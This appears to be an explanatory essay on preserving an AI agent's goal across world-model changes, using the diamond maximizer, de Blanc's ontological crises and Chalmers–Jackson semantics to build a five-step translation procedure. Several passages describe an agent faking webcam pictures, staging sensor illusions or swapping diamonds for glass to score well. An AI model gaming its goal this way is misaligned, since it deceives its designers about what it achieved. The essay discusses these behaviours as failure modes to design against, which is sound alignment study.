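# Translating an AI's goal between world models through a shared base description

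## Why a goal can be lost when a world model changes

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model, the set of states and entities in which it represents its environment. AI researchers also call this the agent's ontology. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) points out that in philosophy the word means the study of what exists. Designers can state the agent's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world model a number for how far it fulfils the goal. If the agent later replaces the model, the rule may no longer apply to anything. Ontology identification is the problem of keeping the goal directed at the same things in the world while the model changes, or, in the usual summary on the discussion site LessWrong, of having the agent go on optimising "the same external facts". It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to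 build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend.

The standard example is an agent whose only goal is to make diamond. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would create as much diamond material as possible, given vast computing power. "Diamond" is the goal term, the word or concept in which the designers state the goal. Yudkowsky picked it because it seems to have a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. With a goal such as happiness or fairness, people would argue about what the goal means before they got to the agent's world model. He also gives the agent a processor that the rest of the universe cannot tamper with, and no rivals of its own kind. These assumptions remove several other hard problems, but they don't provide the link between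 the goal and the agent's picture of the world.

### What the atomic agent does

Yudkowsky uses AIXI as his example, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its future inputs, which include its reward. It gives simpler programs a higher starting probability, revises the probabilities as data come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

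To make AIXI pursue diamond instead, the designers would have to look inside the programs that predict best and count the diamond there. These programs presumably represent the environment somehow, but nobody knows in what format. Yudkowsky's extreme case is a program that simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works on guessing AIXI's next input. A concept like diamond might exist somewhere in that civilisation's thoughts. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help either, since it could make its webcam show them without making any diamonds.

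Yudkowsky therefore narrows the hypotheses in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, the website for explanatory articles that he started. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not nuclei. They allow only hypotheses that are simulated universes of classical atoms, all in one format. Each atom is a token with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose list holds exactly four other type-6 tokens. Yudkowsky calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. In the technical tutorial on LessWrong, its universes may contain up to 10^100 particles spread over 10^50 light-years, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain what goes wrong.

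The design needs two additions to work. Classical physics gets some everyday phenomena badly wrong. For example, it predicts that a hot body radiates without limit at short wavelengths (the "ultraviolet catastrophe"). The simulated laws therefore include whatever ad hoc rules reproduce the phenomena that the designers have observed. Simulating a universe of atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is or what its webcam would record, so every hypothesis contains a single, immensely powerful computer that runs the agent, and a known function that converts simulated light on the webcam into predicted data.

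AIXI-atomic then works in a simple loop:

1. It starts with a probability for each atomic universe.
2. It revises the probabilities in the light of its webcam data.
3. For each available action, it counts the diamond that would follow in each universe, multiplies by that universe's probability and adds up the results.
4. It takes the action with the highest total, and begins again.

AIXI-atomic does what its designers hoped as long as the data fit atomic physics. Problems begin with the first experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A physicist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and electrons around it, and would go on talking about carbon. AIXI-atomic can't do this, because none of its hypotheses describes a universe with nuclei. The simplest atomic universe that accounts for the data is probably one where an enormous computer, built of classical atoms,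 simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the output to the webcam. AIXI-atomic would therefore favor that hypothesis, even though it looks silly to us.

From then on the agent picks actions for their effect on the amount of diamond outside the simulator, in a universe that does not exist. Yudkowsky does not claim to know how it would behave, but there is no particular reason to expect it to turn our own universe into diamond.

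One might think that the mistake was to leave quantum universes out, but letting them in does not help. In the tutorial's second version the hypotheses include universes with other laws of physics, and the utility function returns 0 on all of them because it finds no carbon tokens there. Take some invented figures. The evidence puts a probability of 0.999999 on quantum universes and leaves one in a million for atomic universes that contain a simulator. Write D(a) for the diamond that action a would produce in those atomic universes. The expected utility of a is then

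0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D(a).

The left-hand term is zero whatever the agent does. Only D(a) differs between actions, and multiplying it by a millionth does not change which action scores highest. The agent therefore behaves as it would if it were certain of living beside a giant simulator. Yudkowsky remarks that assigning quantum universes zero probability gives the same behaviour as assigning them all the same utility. In his phrasing, the agent has stopped caring about the vast majority of its probability mass. Nothing signals an error, since there is still a highest-scoring action for the agent to take.

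Training an agent on examples does not remove the problem by itself. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes programmers who label possible outcomes by how much diamond they contain, and who hard-code a tool for finding atoms in the system's first world model. The system then develops a nuclear model whose basic entities are protons, neutrons and electrons. The labels are still correct, but the tool fits only the first model and may find no carbon in the new one. The system would then be indifferent between all outcomes under its main hypothesis, and its choices would depend on hypotheses it considers very unlikely.

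### Two separate difficulties

Yudkowsky distinguishes two things the designers may not know. The first, which he calls the unknown substrate, is what diamond consists of at the most basic level. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, and protons consist of quarks, but there may be something more basic beneath the quarks. Today's designers would not repeat the exact error of AIXI-atomic, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so relying on a design that works only if current physics is final would be a large risk.

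The other difficulty is the unknown representation, where the designers know what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's world model. In the tutorial's example, a programmer sees only ones and zeroes in the model. He tries to locate the concept of carbon by holding graphite, buckytubes (tiny tubes of carbon) and a diamond up to the webcam to see which parts of the model become active. Then the agent recodes its model to save computation, and the programmer has to start the search again. The tutorial describes the first difficulty as binding a goal to an unknown territory, and this one as binding it to an unknown map.

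AIXI-atomic illustrates the problem of the unknown substrate, mainly because that problem is easier to state formally. Yudkowsky expects the unknown representation to cause trouble much sooner. A realistic agent could not track every atom. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it could easily find a more efficient way to encode diamond long before it discovered new physics. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cover both cases by asking how, given a world model and a goal stated in terms of some ontology, one can find that ontology inside the model, and what kinds of world model make this possible.

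Yudkowsky calls the missing step utility rebinding. The agent should decide that its old "carbon atoms" are nuclei with six protons and keep pursuing its goal. He had no candidate formula for this step, and even a good formula would leave unusual cases such as carbon-14 unresolved.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in the comments on the Arbital page, that the whole story is an artefact of the toy goal. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point at the diamond in it, which nobody would do for a goal that mattered. A system that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same mechanism again after its physics changed, or, more likely, its beliefs about the word would shift along with its beliefs about physics. This seems right to me as a criticism of AIXI-atomic as a forecast, because the design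 is too simple to worry about.

Nobody is likely to build that agent. But the objection works only if the learning mechanism has learned something about the word that does not depend on the old model, and it does not specify what that is. Christiano himself acknowledged "some real problem" about getting agents to care about things in the real world.

### Ontological crises

The phrase "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which Pärnpuu credits with the first definition of the problem. De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to state. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer fundamental and may not appear at all, so the agent can no longer score a state.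 De Blanc calls this a crisis because the agent must resolve it before it can make any plans towards its goal.

An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility function refers only to its own inputs, as AIXI's does, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate. He proposes translating the utility function with a mathematical mapping between the states of the two models.

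People go through something similar. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that rested on it. Most changes in our picture of the world are much less disruptive. Jewellers did not have to reconsider their goals when physicists discovered the nucleus. De Blanc ends by suggesting that researchers find out how humans reinterpret their values in new ontologies. Philosophers have long studied one part of that question, which is how a word keeps applying to the same things when beliefs about the world change.

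### Working out what a word applies to

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that all truths about the world can, in principle, be worked out from a limited class of truths. Someone who knew every truth in that class, had the relevant concepts and reasoned well enough could tell whether there is water in the next valley or whether a given stone is a diamond. A truth that can be worked out this way is "scrutable". In *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, Chalmers requires the class to be "compact", meaning that it uses only a small number of families of expressions and no trick that would make the claim trivial, such as packing the whole state of the world into a single number. The thesis comes in several versions, and critics dispute whether it holds in general and whether a speaker's judgements about cases fix what a word refers to.

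The extension of a term is what it applies to in a given scenario. In the actual world, the extension of "water" is the H2O in lakes, rain and kitchen taps.

A scenario is a maximally specific way the world might be that reasoning without observation cannot rule out. *The nature of epistemic space* (Chalmers, 2011) motivates the idea with the everyday thought that when something may be so for all a person knows, there is a scenario in which it is so. For example, a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam supposes that the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes is a compound other than H2O, called XYZ. Chemists have shown that it is not, but they needed experiments to do so because reasoning alone could not rule it out. There is therefore a scenario in which the lakes are full of XYZ.

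The epistemic intension of a term, also called its primary intension, is the function from scenarios, each supposed to be the actual world, to the term's extension in them. For "water" it returns H2O in the scenario where the lakes hold H2O, and XYZ in the scenario where they hold XYZ. Supposing that the scenario is actual matters because someone who takes it as settled that our water is H2O, and then imagines a distant planet with lakes of XYZ, will usually deny that the planet has water. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) describes both ways of considering a scenario, and attributes to Frank Jackson a close relative of the epistemic intension, the A-intension. Only considering the scenario as actual is relevant to an agent that has just learned what its own world is like.

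A competent speaker can judge the two cases without being able to define "water", much as people can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rules of grammar. The diamond agent's designers likewise had a concept of diamond that went beyond the rule they wrote. That rule, "type-6 tokens with four type-6 neighbours", gave the right answer in scenarios with basic carbon atoms and no answer anywhere else. But if someone had described a world of nuclei and electrons to the designers, they could have picked out the diamonds.

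Using that ability requires a description in words the designers already understand, one that does not simply tell them where the diamonds are. A base vocabulary is a limited set of terms for describing scenarios that excludes the goal term and its near-synonyms. A base description describes a scenario using only the base vocabulary. The judge is the person, group or system that decides what the goal term applies to in a described scenario. A scenario is unsettled if the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A description map is a function that gives, for each state of a world model, its base description or a probability distribution over base descriptions. With a description map for the new model, the agent could score a state using its base description, even if all the old model's tokens had disappeared.

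The step from a base description to an extension draws on the work of Chalmers and Jackson. The requirement that a goal survive a change of model comes from de Blanc, Yudkowsky and Soares. Combining the two, by using the base description to connect an old world model to a new one, is a reconstruction.

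## The procedure from start to finish, with a small example

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Choose a base vocabulary.** The designers pick terms that leave out "diamond" and its near-synonyms, and that they expect to go on using whatever physics turns out to be true.
2. **Fix the goal term's extension.** For each base description, the judge decides what in the described scenario is diamond, if anything is.
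3. **Build a description map for the new model.** When the agent replaces its world model, a person or a program works out a base description for each state of the new one.
4. **Compose the two.** To score a new state, the agent takes the state's base description, finds the judge's verdict on it, and converts the amount of diamond into a number.
5. **Set a rule for unsettled scenarios.** The designers decide what the agent should do where the judge has no clear verdict.

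No judge could give a verdict on every description in advance, so in practice the judge would decide cases as they came up, or decide enough of them for a system to learn the rest.

Steps 1 and 2 come from the philosophers, mainly Chalmers and Jackson in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001). Step 3 adapts de Blanc's proposed mapping, which goes directly from new states to old ones. Step 4 is a reconstruction. One possible rule for step 5 is Yudkowsky's suggestion on Arbital that an AI should ask its programmers about ambiguous cases.

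Only the description map changes from one model to the next. The judge's verdicts and the value that the designers put on diamond stay the same. This fits the principle in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that new theories about what things are made of should not, by default, affect what we value. The page presents this as a norm, not as a description of how people or agents behave. The five steps don't argue for the norm, so they give no reason to reconsider to someone who thinks the discovery of the nucleus was a good reason to stop wanting diamonds.

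### Three grams of diamond

Suppose a state of the agent's old, atomic model contains a tray with three solids on it: 3 g of carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, 2 g of graphite (carbon in flat sheets where each atom bonds to three others), and 1 g of silicon.

The old rule counts type-6 tokens bonded to exactly four other type-6 tokens. The 3 g of diamond contains about 1.5 × 10^23 carbon atoms. The rule counts nearly all of them, leaving out only those at the surface, so the total comes to 3 g. It excludes the graphite's 10^23 type-6 tokens because each has only three neighbours. It also excludes the silicon atoms, which have four neighbours but are type 14.

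In the nuclear model, the same tray is a list of nuclei, each with a given number of protons and neutrons, and a cloud of electrons around them. The model has no type numbers or bond lists. The old rule returns 0 for this tray, as it would for an empty tray or one holding a tonne of diamond.

For the base description, take two features that a chemist could establish without knowing what is inside an atom. The bonding pattern is the number of neighbours of the same kind that each of the solid's smallest chemical units holds on to, and how they are arranged. The combustion product is whatever the solid turns into when it burns in oxygen. The atomic model supplies the bonding pattern directly from its lists. In the nuclear model, a program can look for pairs of nuclei that share electrons. Both models can simulate a fire. They give the same description:

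| Mass | Neighbours of the same kind | Combustion product | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g | four | a gas that turns limewater cloudy | diamond |
| 2 g | three, in flat sheets | a gas that turns limewater cloudy | not diamond |
| 1 g | four | a white solid | not diamond |

The judge sees only the first three columns, which mention neither diamond nor carbon. Both features are needed, because with only the bonding pattern the judge would also count the silicon and get 4 g, and with only the combustion product the judge would also count the graphite and get 5 g. With both features, the judge gets 3 g in either model, because the two models give the same description.

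The example is easy because chemists already know how to describe a bond in terms of nuclei and electrons, so they could write the program for the nuclear model. For a model that a machine had learned, writing the program might be the hardest part.

The new model may also be uncertain about the tray. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the 3 g solid being in sheets. The description map then gives two descriptions, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.

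### The formula

Write S0 and S1 for the sets of states of the old and new models, and D for the set of base descriptions. The procedure uses four functions:

- b0, from S0 to D, is the description map of the old model.
- b1, from S1 to D, is the description map of the new model.
- E gives, for each base description in D, the extension of the goal term.
- v gives the value that the designers put on that extension, as a number.

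The utilities of old and new states are then

U0 = v∘E∘b0 and U1 = v∘E∘b1,

where the small circle means that the function on its right applies first. If b1 gives probabilities, then U1(s) is the sum, over all descriptions d, of the probability of d given s times v(E(d)).

In the example, E picks out the solid in the top row of the table and v returns its mass. It helps to keep E and v separate because E depends on what the word "diamond" means, while v depends on how much the designers want diamond. Designers who cared less about each additional gram could let v be the square root of the mass, and their agent would score the tray at about 1.73 in both models.

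How does this compare with translating the states directly? Let t be a function that gives an old state for every new one, so that the agent scores a new state s by U0(t(s)). Now suppose that b0 is one-to-one, meaning that no two old states share a base description, and that every description of a new state is also the description of some old state. Each new state s then has exactly one old counterpart with the same description, which is t(s) = b0⁻¹(b1(s)). Substituting this gives

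U0(t(s)) = v(E(b0(b0⁻¹(b1(s))))) = v(E(b1(s))) = U1(s).

Under these two conditions both approaches give every state the same score, and the base vocabulary is just a way of finding t.

The requirement that b0 be one-to-one matters little if the designers use U0. When several old states share a description, t has several candidates to choose from, but they all have the same U0, because U0 depends on a state only through its description. The choice can matter if the designers keep using their original rule, which can give different scores to states with the same description. For example, nearly every atom in a single 3 g crystal has four neighbours, while many atoms in a very fine powder lie at a surface and have fewer, so the rule gives the powder a lower score. The table above would be the same for both. If the judge regards diamond dust as diamond, the original rule was already slightly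 wrong before anyone discovered a nucleus. The designers could catch such errors early by comparing the rule with U0 on states of the old model.

The two approaches differ in whether they require every new description to occur in the old model. Suppose we add to the tray 1 g of a solid made of carbon-14, with the same four bonds as ordinary diamond. Its atoms are about a sixth heavier, and half of them turn into nitrogen in roughly 5,700 years. The atomic model has only one kind of carbon atom, so none of its states fits a description that includes these facts. A direct translation must still map the new state to an old one, and the nearest is a tray with 4 g of ordinary four-bonded carbon. The agent therefore scores the tray at 4, so carbon-14 counts toward the goal even though nobody considered whether it should.

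Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that redefining a category in terms of newly discovered parts may implicitly decide cases that nobody has met before. In his more serious example, redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities would settle whether a chimpanzee is a person, and with it how much we should care about chimpanzees. The five steps put the case to a judge, who can answer 3 g or 4 g or decline to answer, but they don't make such decisions easier.

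This only works if the base vocabulary can distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon. If it includes only bonding pattern and combustion product, as in the table, the two have the same description, and the AI would count carbon-14 without asking anyone, just as it would under the direct translation.

If the judge declines to answer, Yudkowsky advises against treating the doubt like the 10% chance of graphite and taking an average. When several things in the model might be the one the goal refers to, he would have the AI ask its programmers instead of optimising for a probabilistic mix, especially if the candidates call for different strategies. The agent can reduce its doubt about what is on the tray by looking more closely, but that won't tell it whether the designers meant to include carbon-14.

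Yudkowsky also points out that the AI needs a concept of "programmer" to know whom to ask. If its old model represented programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it could be unable to find them after switching to a model based on quantum fields. Under this procedure, the designers would have to treat "programmer" as a goal term too, and take it through the same steps before the agent first needed to ask a question.

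### Why the designers need no definition

Step 2 asks the judge for verdicts on cases, which is much less than asking for a definition. The verdicts might still seem to depend on a definition, because if a judge can identify the diamonds from a description that doesn't use the word "diamond", then "diamond" should be definable in the description's terms.

Chalmers and Jackson reject this inference, using an example of the kind the philosopher Edmund Gettier made famous. Smith believes, with justification, that Jones owns a Ford. He has no beliefs about where Brown is. From his belief about Jones, Smith validly infers and believes that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact, Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

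Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge, because he is right only by luck. (The paper's printed conclusion refers to "John", evidently a slip for Smith.) A reader who has the concept of knowledge can reach this conclusion by thinking about the case, without further observation, even though the description never uses the word "know".

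Philosophers had by then spent four decades trying to define knowledge in a way that handles such cases. No definition had won wide acceptance, and each new proposal quickly met counterexamples. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that the verdict on Smith does not depend on a definition. If anything, definitions depend on verdicts, since philosophers drop a proposed definition when it conflicts with their verdicts on cases.

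An opponent could reply that people judge the case by a simpler principle, such as that a belief inferred solely from a false belief is never knowledge. The principle would be a sufficient condition for lacking knowledge, even if nobody can state a full definition. Chalmers and Jackson answer that this would be interesting only if the full list of such conditions were finite. Philosophers could then turn the list into a satisfactory definition, which they have not managed to do. The proposed conditions also have to be tested against cases in the same way.

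Jackson is somewhat more hopeful than the other author about finite definitions, particularly if philosophers may clear up confusions in the everyday concept along the way. This disagreement matters little to an AI's designers, who have the verdicts either way and can use a good definition, if someone finds one, as a compact way of writing down E.

According to Chalmers and Jackson, people can usually match a concept more closely with increasingly complex expressions, but they may never match it exactly. The designers' old rule was one of these approximations. It looked like a definition because diamond is such a simple case.

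Extending the argument from the concept of knowledge to other concepts requires two further claims. The first is that speakers can also judge cases in scenarios other than the actual one. The procedure needs this because at step 2 nobody knows what physics the new model will contain. Chalmers, in *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, treats this as a natural generalisation and uses the XYZ case as his example. The second claim is an idealisation. Speakers make mistakes, much as they may get 68 + 57 wrong, so E must record what a speaker would conclude after enough careful reasoning, not their first reaction.

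Chalmers and Jackson caution in a footnote that when a scenario departs very far from what we take for granted about the world, it may be unclear whether some of our concepts still apply. This matters for an agent whose next model may be stranger than anything in current physics, which is why the procedure includes step 5.

### How much of the scenario the judge must see

A judge also needs enough information. According to Chalmers and Jackson, nobody can know by reflection alone that a glass of H2O is a glass of water. That takes further facts about how H2O behaves and where it occurs, for example that it fills the lakes. Once the description includes those facts, a judge can conclude by reflection that the glass contains water.

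Strictly speaking, the table of three solids leaves out information the judge needs. It works because we assume that the rest of the world is the familiar one, in which the hard, clear stones that jewellers cut have four bonds per atom and burn to a gas. If those stones had always been made of something else, "diamond" would refer to that other substance, and the judge would have to know this. A base description therefore has to cover the people who used the word and what they used it for, as well as the tray.

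This creates a loophole. Suppose the judge treats each outcome of the agent's actions as a new candidate for the actual world and asks what people there apply the word to. The agent might then do well by filling the jewellers' shops with glass, which is much cheaper to make than diamond, and waiting until everyone had forgotten the older stones.

Chalmers (2004) provides a device that closes this gap. He describes scenarios as "centered worlds", which are possible worlds with a marked individual and time, to represent the point of view of someone using a word. Here the centre is the designers at the moment they set the goal. "Diamond" then applies to whatever is of the same kind as the stones around them at that moment, and nothing the agent does later can change which stones those were. Placing the centre there is a reconstruction, but Yudkowsky saw the need for something like it. His list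 of further work on Arbital includes an analysis showing that an agent will treat the boundaries of its goal's categories as a historical fact rather than something in its own future.

### Earlier proposals of a similar kind

The most similar proposal in AI is also Yudkowsky's. He suggests that if the designers understood the agent's hypotheses well enough, they could write a program that searches the model for things fitting a structural description. For carbon, it would look for things made of six smaller things of one sort, near six of a second sort and six of a third. For diamond, it would look for such things bound to four others like them in a tetrahedral pattern. The designers could run the program again whenever the agent's representation changed, which corresponds to steps 3 and 4. But the structural description is a definition in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons, so it works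 only if the model contains something that matches them, and the proposal has no judge to consult when it doesn't.

*Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 paper, draws on Husserl and Heidegger, among other philosophers, rather than on Chalmers or Jackson. It argues that humans and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own standpoint, and that these pictures do not line up automatically. It therefore proposes a "meeting point" where the pictures can interact, so that the model's reasoning remains answerable to what people care about. A base vocabulary could serve roughly this purpose.

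The closest earlier link between two-dimensional semantics and an AI's goals appears to be June Ku's work. In an online discussion about how to find concepts inside a model, Ku defended a theory of meaning based on intensions and pointed readers to Chalmers for the details. Ku had already built this idea into a design for an ethical AI, which *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces.

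The design assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The AI first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain carries out. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure and compress its behaviour well, and it should also interpret the person as being as reasonable as possible. The AI then works out what the brain's concepts refer to. It starts with sense data, which refer to themselves, and builds up from these by logical and causal combination. This gives a set of values in terms of events in the world.

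A commenter on the post doubted that anyone knows how to compute some steps, such as finding the values of a person's "rational self". Ku replied that the only uncomputable part known so far was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces given data. A finite approximation could replace it, though the running time would still be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

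Ku's design and the five steps both use the idea that a goal can be preserved as a function from possible worlds to the things the goal concerns. Ku's AI reads that function off a brain, whereas the procedure here gets it by describing cases to a judge and recording the answers. Ku's AI also has the complete low-level model from the start, so it never has to carry a goal from one model to another, and the design has no counterpart to a base vocabulary or a description map.

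## Choosing the base vocabulary

Two features, a bonding pattern and a combustion product, were enough for a tray of three familiar solids. An agent that may one day replace its physics needs a base vocabulary that covers a good deal more. The vocabulary has to meet four demands:

- It leaves out the goal term and its near-synonyms.
- A description in it gives the judge enough to decide what the goal term applies to.
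- It is small.
- People can express it in world models that nobody has built yet.

Every item on this list except the last comes from the philosophical work of Chalmers and Jackson. They don't supply the last because they ask what an ideal reasoner could work out about the world, and such a reasoner never has to switch models. That item comes from Yudkowsky, who warns on Arbital against AI designs that assume we already know the world's basic constituents. The combined list is a reconstruction from these sources.

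### How the demands conflict

Some goal terms can't be left out of the base. Chalmers and Jackson suspect that nobody could work out truths about time from information that doesn't already involve time, and they mention space, cause and consciousness as other possible cases. If the goal were that no conscious being suffers, the designers might have to put "conscious" in the base. The judge would then have little left to decide, and the description map would have to find consciousness in the new model directly. A goal about diamond doesn't have this problem, but many of the goals people care about most may.

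In *Constructing the World* (2012), Chalmers measures the size of a base vocabulary in families of terms, with all the words for space and time making one family and all the words for conscious experience another. He considers fewer than about ten families ideal, twenty acceptable, and more than a hundred "pushing things". He expects such a base to do without ordinary names, words for natural kinds such as "water" and "kangaroo", and words for artefacts such as "car". One way to reach such a base, described in his 2004 paper, is to remove terms one at a time for as long as the remaining ones still settle everything.

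Each term the designers remove from the base vocabulary is one less thing to look for in the new model. But a smaller vocabulary gives the judge longer descriptions to read, because a jeweller's shop takes far longer to describe in terms of mass and position than in terms of shelves and stones. Shrinking the vocabulary also tends to push it towards fundamental physics, the part of our picture of the world that a new theory is most likely to replace. Words like "hard", "stone" and "burns" have survived every revolution in physics so far, but they are numerous and vague, and some are close in meaning to the goal term.

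Chalmers notes that several bases could each be sufficient, and that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought people could choose between them only on practical grounds. The designers can therefore use a larger base than necessary if its terms are easier to find in a new model.

### Sensor readings

The agent's own inputs are the easiest terms to find, because any model the agent uses has to predict them and so already provides the description map. This is why AIXI's goal still applies when its model changes.

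A simple case is the corridor de Blanc uses to test his own translation method. The agent's old model has four places in a row and its new model has five. The agent can step left or right, and its sensor reads left end, right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. With sensor readings as the base, the goal carries over immediately, because the right end gives the same reading in both models. De Blanc's mapping gives the same result.

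If the goal were instead to stand on the second place from the left, the judge could not tell the two middle places of the old model apart, because both give the reading "neither". The designers could add the readings that the agent would get if it moved. The second place from the left would then be the place that gives "neither" now and "left end" after one step to the left, which describes only one place in each model. The judge could rule out the middle place of the five-place model because it is two steps from either end. De Blanc's mapping has no judge and spreads this middle place over the two old middle places with weights of 0.503 and 0.496, so under the changed goal the agent would give it about half the full value.

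Possible readings make a much better base than actual ones. Phenomenalism is the extreme philosophical version of this idea, claiming that the complete truth about actual and possible experiences settles every other truth. Chalmers and Jackson think that experience gives us some real information about the world, but that it leaves many illusions possible unless phenomenalism is true.

If the base vocabulary consists of sensor readings, a vault full of diamonds has the same base description as a screen showing diamonds in front of the lens, so the judge must give both the same verdict. An agent with a goal would have a reason to produce such illusions, as with Yudkowsky's faked webcam pictures. De Blanc's objection to reward signals concerns the same weakness.

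Christiano's comment on the Arbital page defends using perceptions as evidence rather than as the goal. The indirect proposals he has in mind define an agent's behavior directly in terms of what it perceives, and have it learn from those perceptions what words refer to. A goal learned this way can still be about diamonds themselves. De Blanc's objection applies only when the agent wants the perceptions themselves.

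### Microphysics

Physics offers the most exact vocabulary. Chalmers and Jackson's microphysical truths cover the fundamental entities, their properties and the laws that govern them, "in the language of a completed physics". From the positions, velocities and masses of the particles, a reasoner could calculate the density of any region and identify which regions contain matter that moves together as one object. Chalmers and Jackson regard this as only a change of scale that requires no translation between vocabularies. Given enough time, a judge could use the same method to find the tray and the solids on it.

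However, nobody has a complete physics. If the designers used today's particles as the base, they would repeat the mistake of AIXI-atomic at a lower level of physics. Once the agent adopted a model without quarks, the description map would have to find which new entities correspond to quarks, a search the base was meant to avoid.

The coarse part of physics looks safer. In the Chalmers glossary, the physical part of the base also includes truths about large objects, stated in the language of classical physics. Mass, shape and speed were useful for describing planets before anyone had evidence of atoms, and they still are. They distinguish diamond from many other things, but a heavy lead glass can match its shape and density. To tell them apart, the judge needs to know how they behave, for example that diamond scratches sapphire and the glass doesn't.

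### Observable and causal facts

Chalmers and Jackson describe "water" using four kinds of fact: how a substance looks, how it behaves, what it consists of and where it is found. None of these has to be microphysical. In the tray example, the bonding pattern concerned composition and the fire concerned behavior, while the rest of the familiar world supplied the facts about how the substance looks and where it is found.

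The weakness of that example is that it uses words for natural kinds, "limewater" in the judge's table and "oxygen" for what the fire needed. The new model may contain nothing with either label, so the designers would have to find limewater before they could find diamond. They can often replace such words with a description of what the thing does, such as "the part of the air that fires use up" for "oxygen". They could also replace the limewater test with a scratch test.

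Causal terms help because they let a goal refer to "the causes of pictures of diamonds". Yudkowsky considers restricting the agent's hypotheses to a causal language, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, in which each variable depends with some probability on others at the same moment or the one before. The cause of a picture can be identified in such a network, but not in an arbitrary program that predicts webcam data. If the designers label genuine pictures, a screen in front of the lens no longer counts as success, because it is a different kind of cause.

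This can fail in several ways. The simplest network that fits the data might be one that simulates some other program, in which case its variables would not correspond to ordinary objects. A picture also has many causes, including the stone, the lamp and the lens, and the designers mean only one of them. Arbital's page describes a third case, which it credits to Christiano. Suppose distant superintelligences predictably simulate many AIs that cannot tell whether they are simulated. An agent that can reason about this might conclude that the most probable cause of its data is whatever those superintelligences chose.

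### Chalmers and Jackson's full base

Chalmers and Jackson propose a base in four parts, which they abbreviate as PQTI:

| Part | Content | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| P | the truths of a completed physics, including its laws | Is this stone built like the ones in the shop? |
| Q | what it is like to be each conscious subject at each moment | Is the stone blue? |
| T | a "that's all" clause: the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q imply | Is there no more of it anywhere? |
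| I | who the speaker is and what time it is now | Are these my operators? |

Chalmers and Jackson include Q because whether something is blue or hot arguably depends on the experiences it causes in people. Some philosophers believe that P already implies Q, but including Q is harmless if they are right, so Chalmers and Jackson don't have to settle the question. A designer might need Q to specify blue diamonds but not plain ones.

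Chalmers and Jackson argue in two steps that the four parts are enough. First, PQTI implies complete information about the structure, behavior, composition, distribution and appearance of everything large enough to see. Second, that information settles ordinary questions, such as whether a given liquid is water, because it rules out every way of being wrong. Facts about structure rule out hallucinations, facts about composition rule out lookalikes, and facts about distribution rule out surprises in the past or future. They say that a conclusive argument would need much more detail, and that they are giving reasons to find the thesis plausible.

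Designers can't use PQTI as it stands, because it requires a theory of physics that nobody has and a single description would be enormous. They can still use it as a checklist when they cut down a base vocabulary, and they are most likely to forget its last two parts.

**The closure clause.** Suppose the goal is that no smallpox virus remains anywhere, and the base description covers every known laboratory and shows that all the freezers are empty. The judge still cannot conclude that the goal is fulfilled, because the description also fits a world with one more vial in a forgotten cupboard. Any description that is a list of things that exist has this gap. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate it with angels and ectoplasm, which no list of physical truths excludes.

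T closes the gap by restricting the judge to minimal worlds, which are those that fit the description and outstrip no other world that fits it. One world "outstrips" another if it contains a duplicate of the whole of the other as a proper part, and the reverse is not true. The world with the extra vial outstrips the otherwise identical world without it, so T excludes the world with the vial and the judge can answer yes.

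A goal that something should exist does not need the clause T. Chalmers calls a sentence positive if it remains true however much we add to the world, as "There is at least 3 g of diamond" does and "There is exactly 3 g" does not. Even the diamond agent needs T if its score is the total amount of diamond, because without T a description that lists 3 g establishes only that there is at least 3 g.

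The clause T has to fit the vocabulary. Chalmers and Jackson point out that they must rewrite T after adding Q, because the old clause allowed nothing beyond what P implies. That clause is false if there are facts about experience that P does not imply. An agent's designers would face the same problem if a new model contained kinds of things that the base could not describe. Chalmers accepts that scenarios with alien kinds would need extra vocabulary, but he expects the total vocabulary to stay limited.

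**The marker.** Suppose a company runs copies of the same agent in two data centres with different operators. An objective description of the world covers both centres and both teams and is equally true for both copies, so it doesn't determine who "my operators" are. "The water here" has the same problem if a distant planet has lakes of some other liquid that looks just like water.

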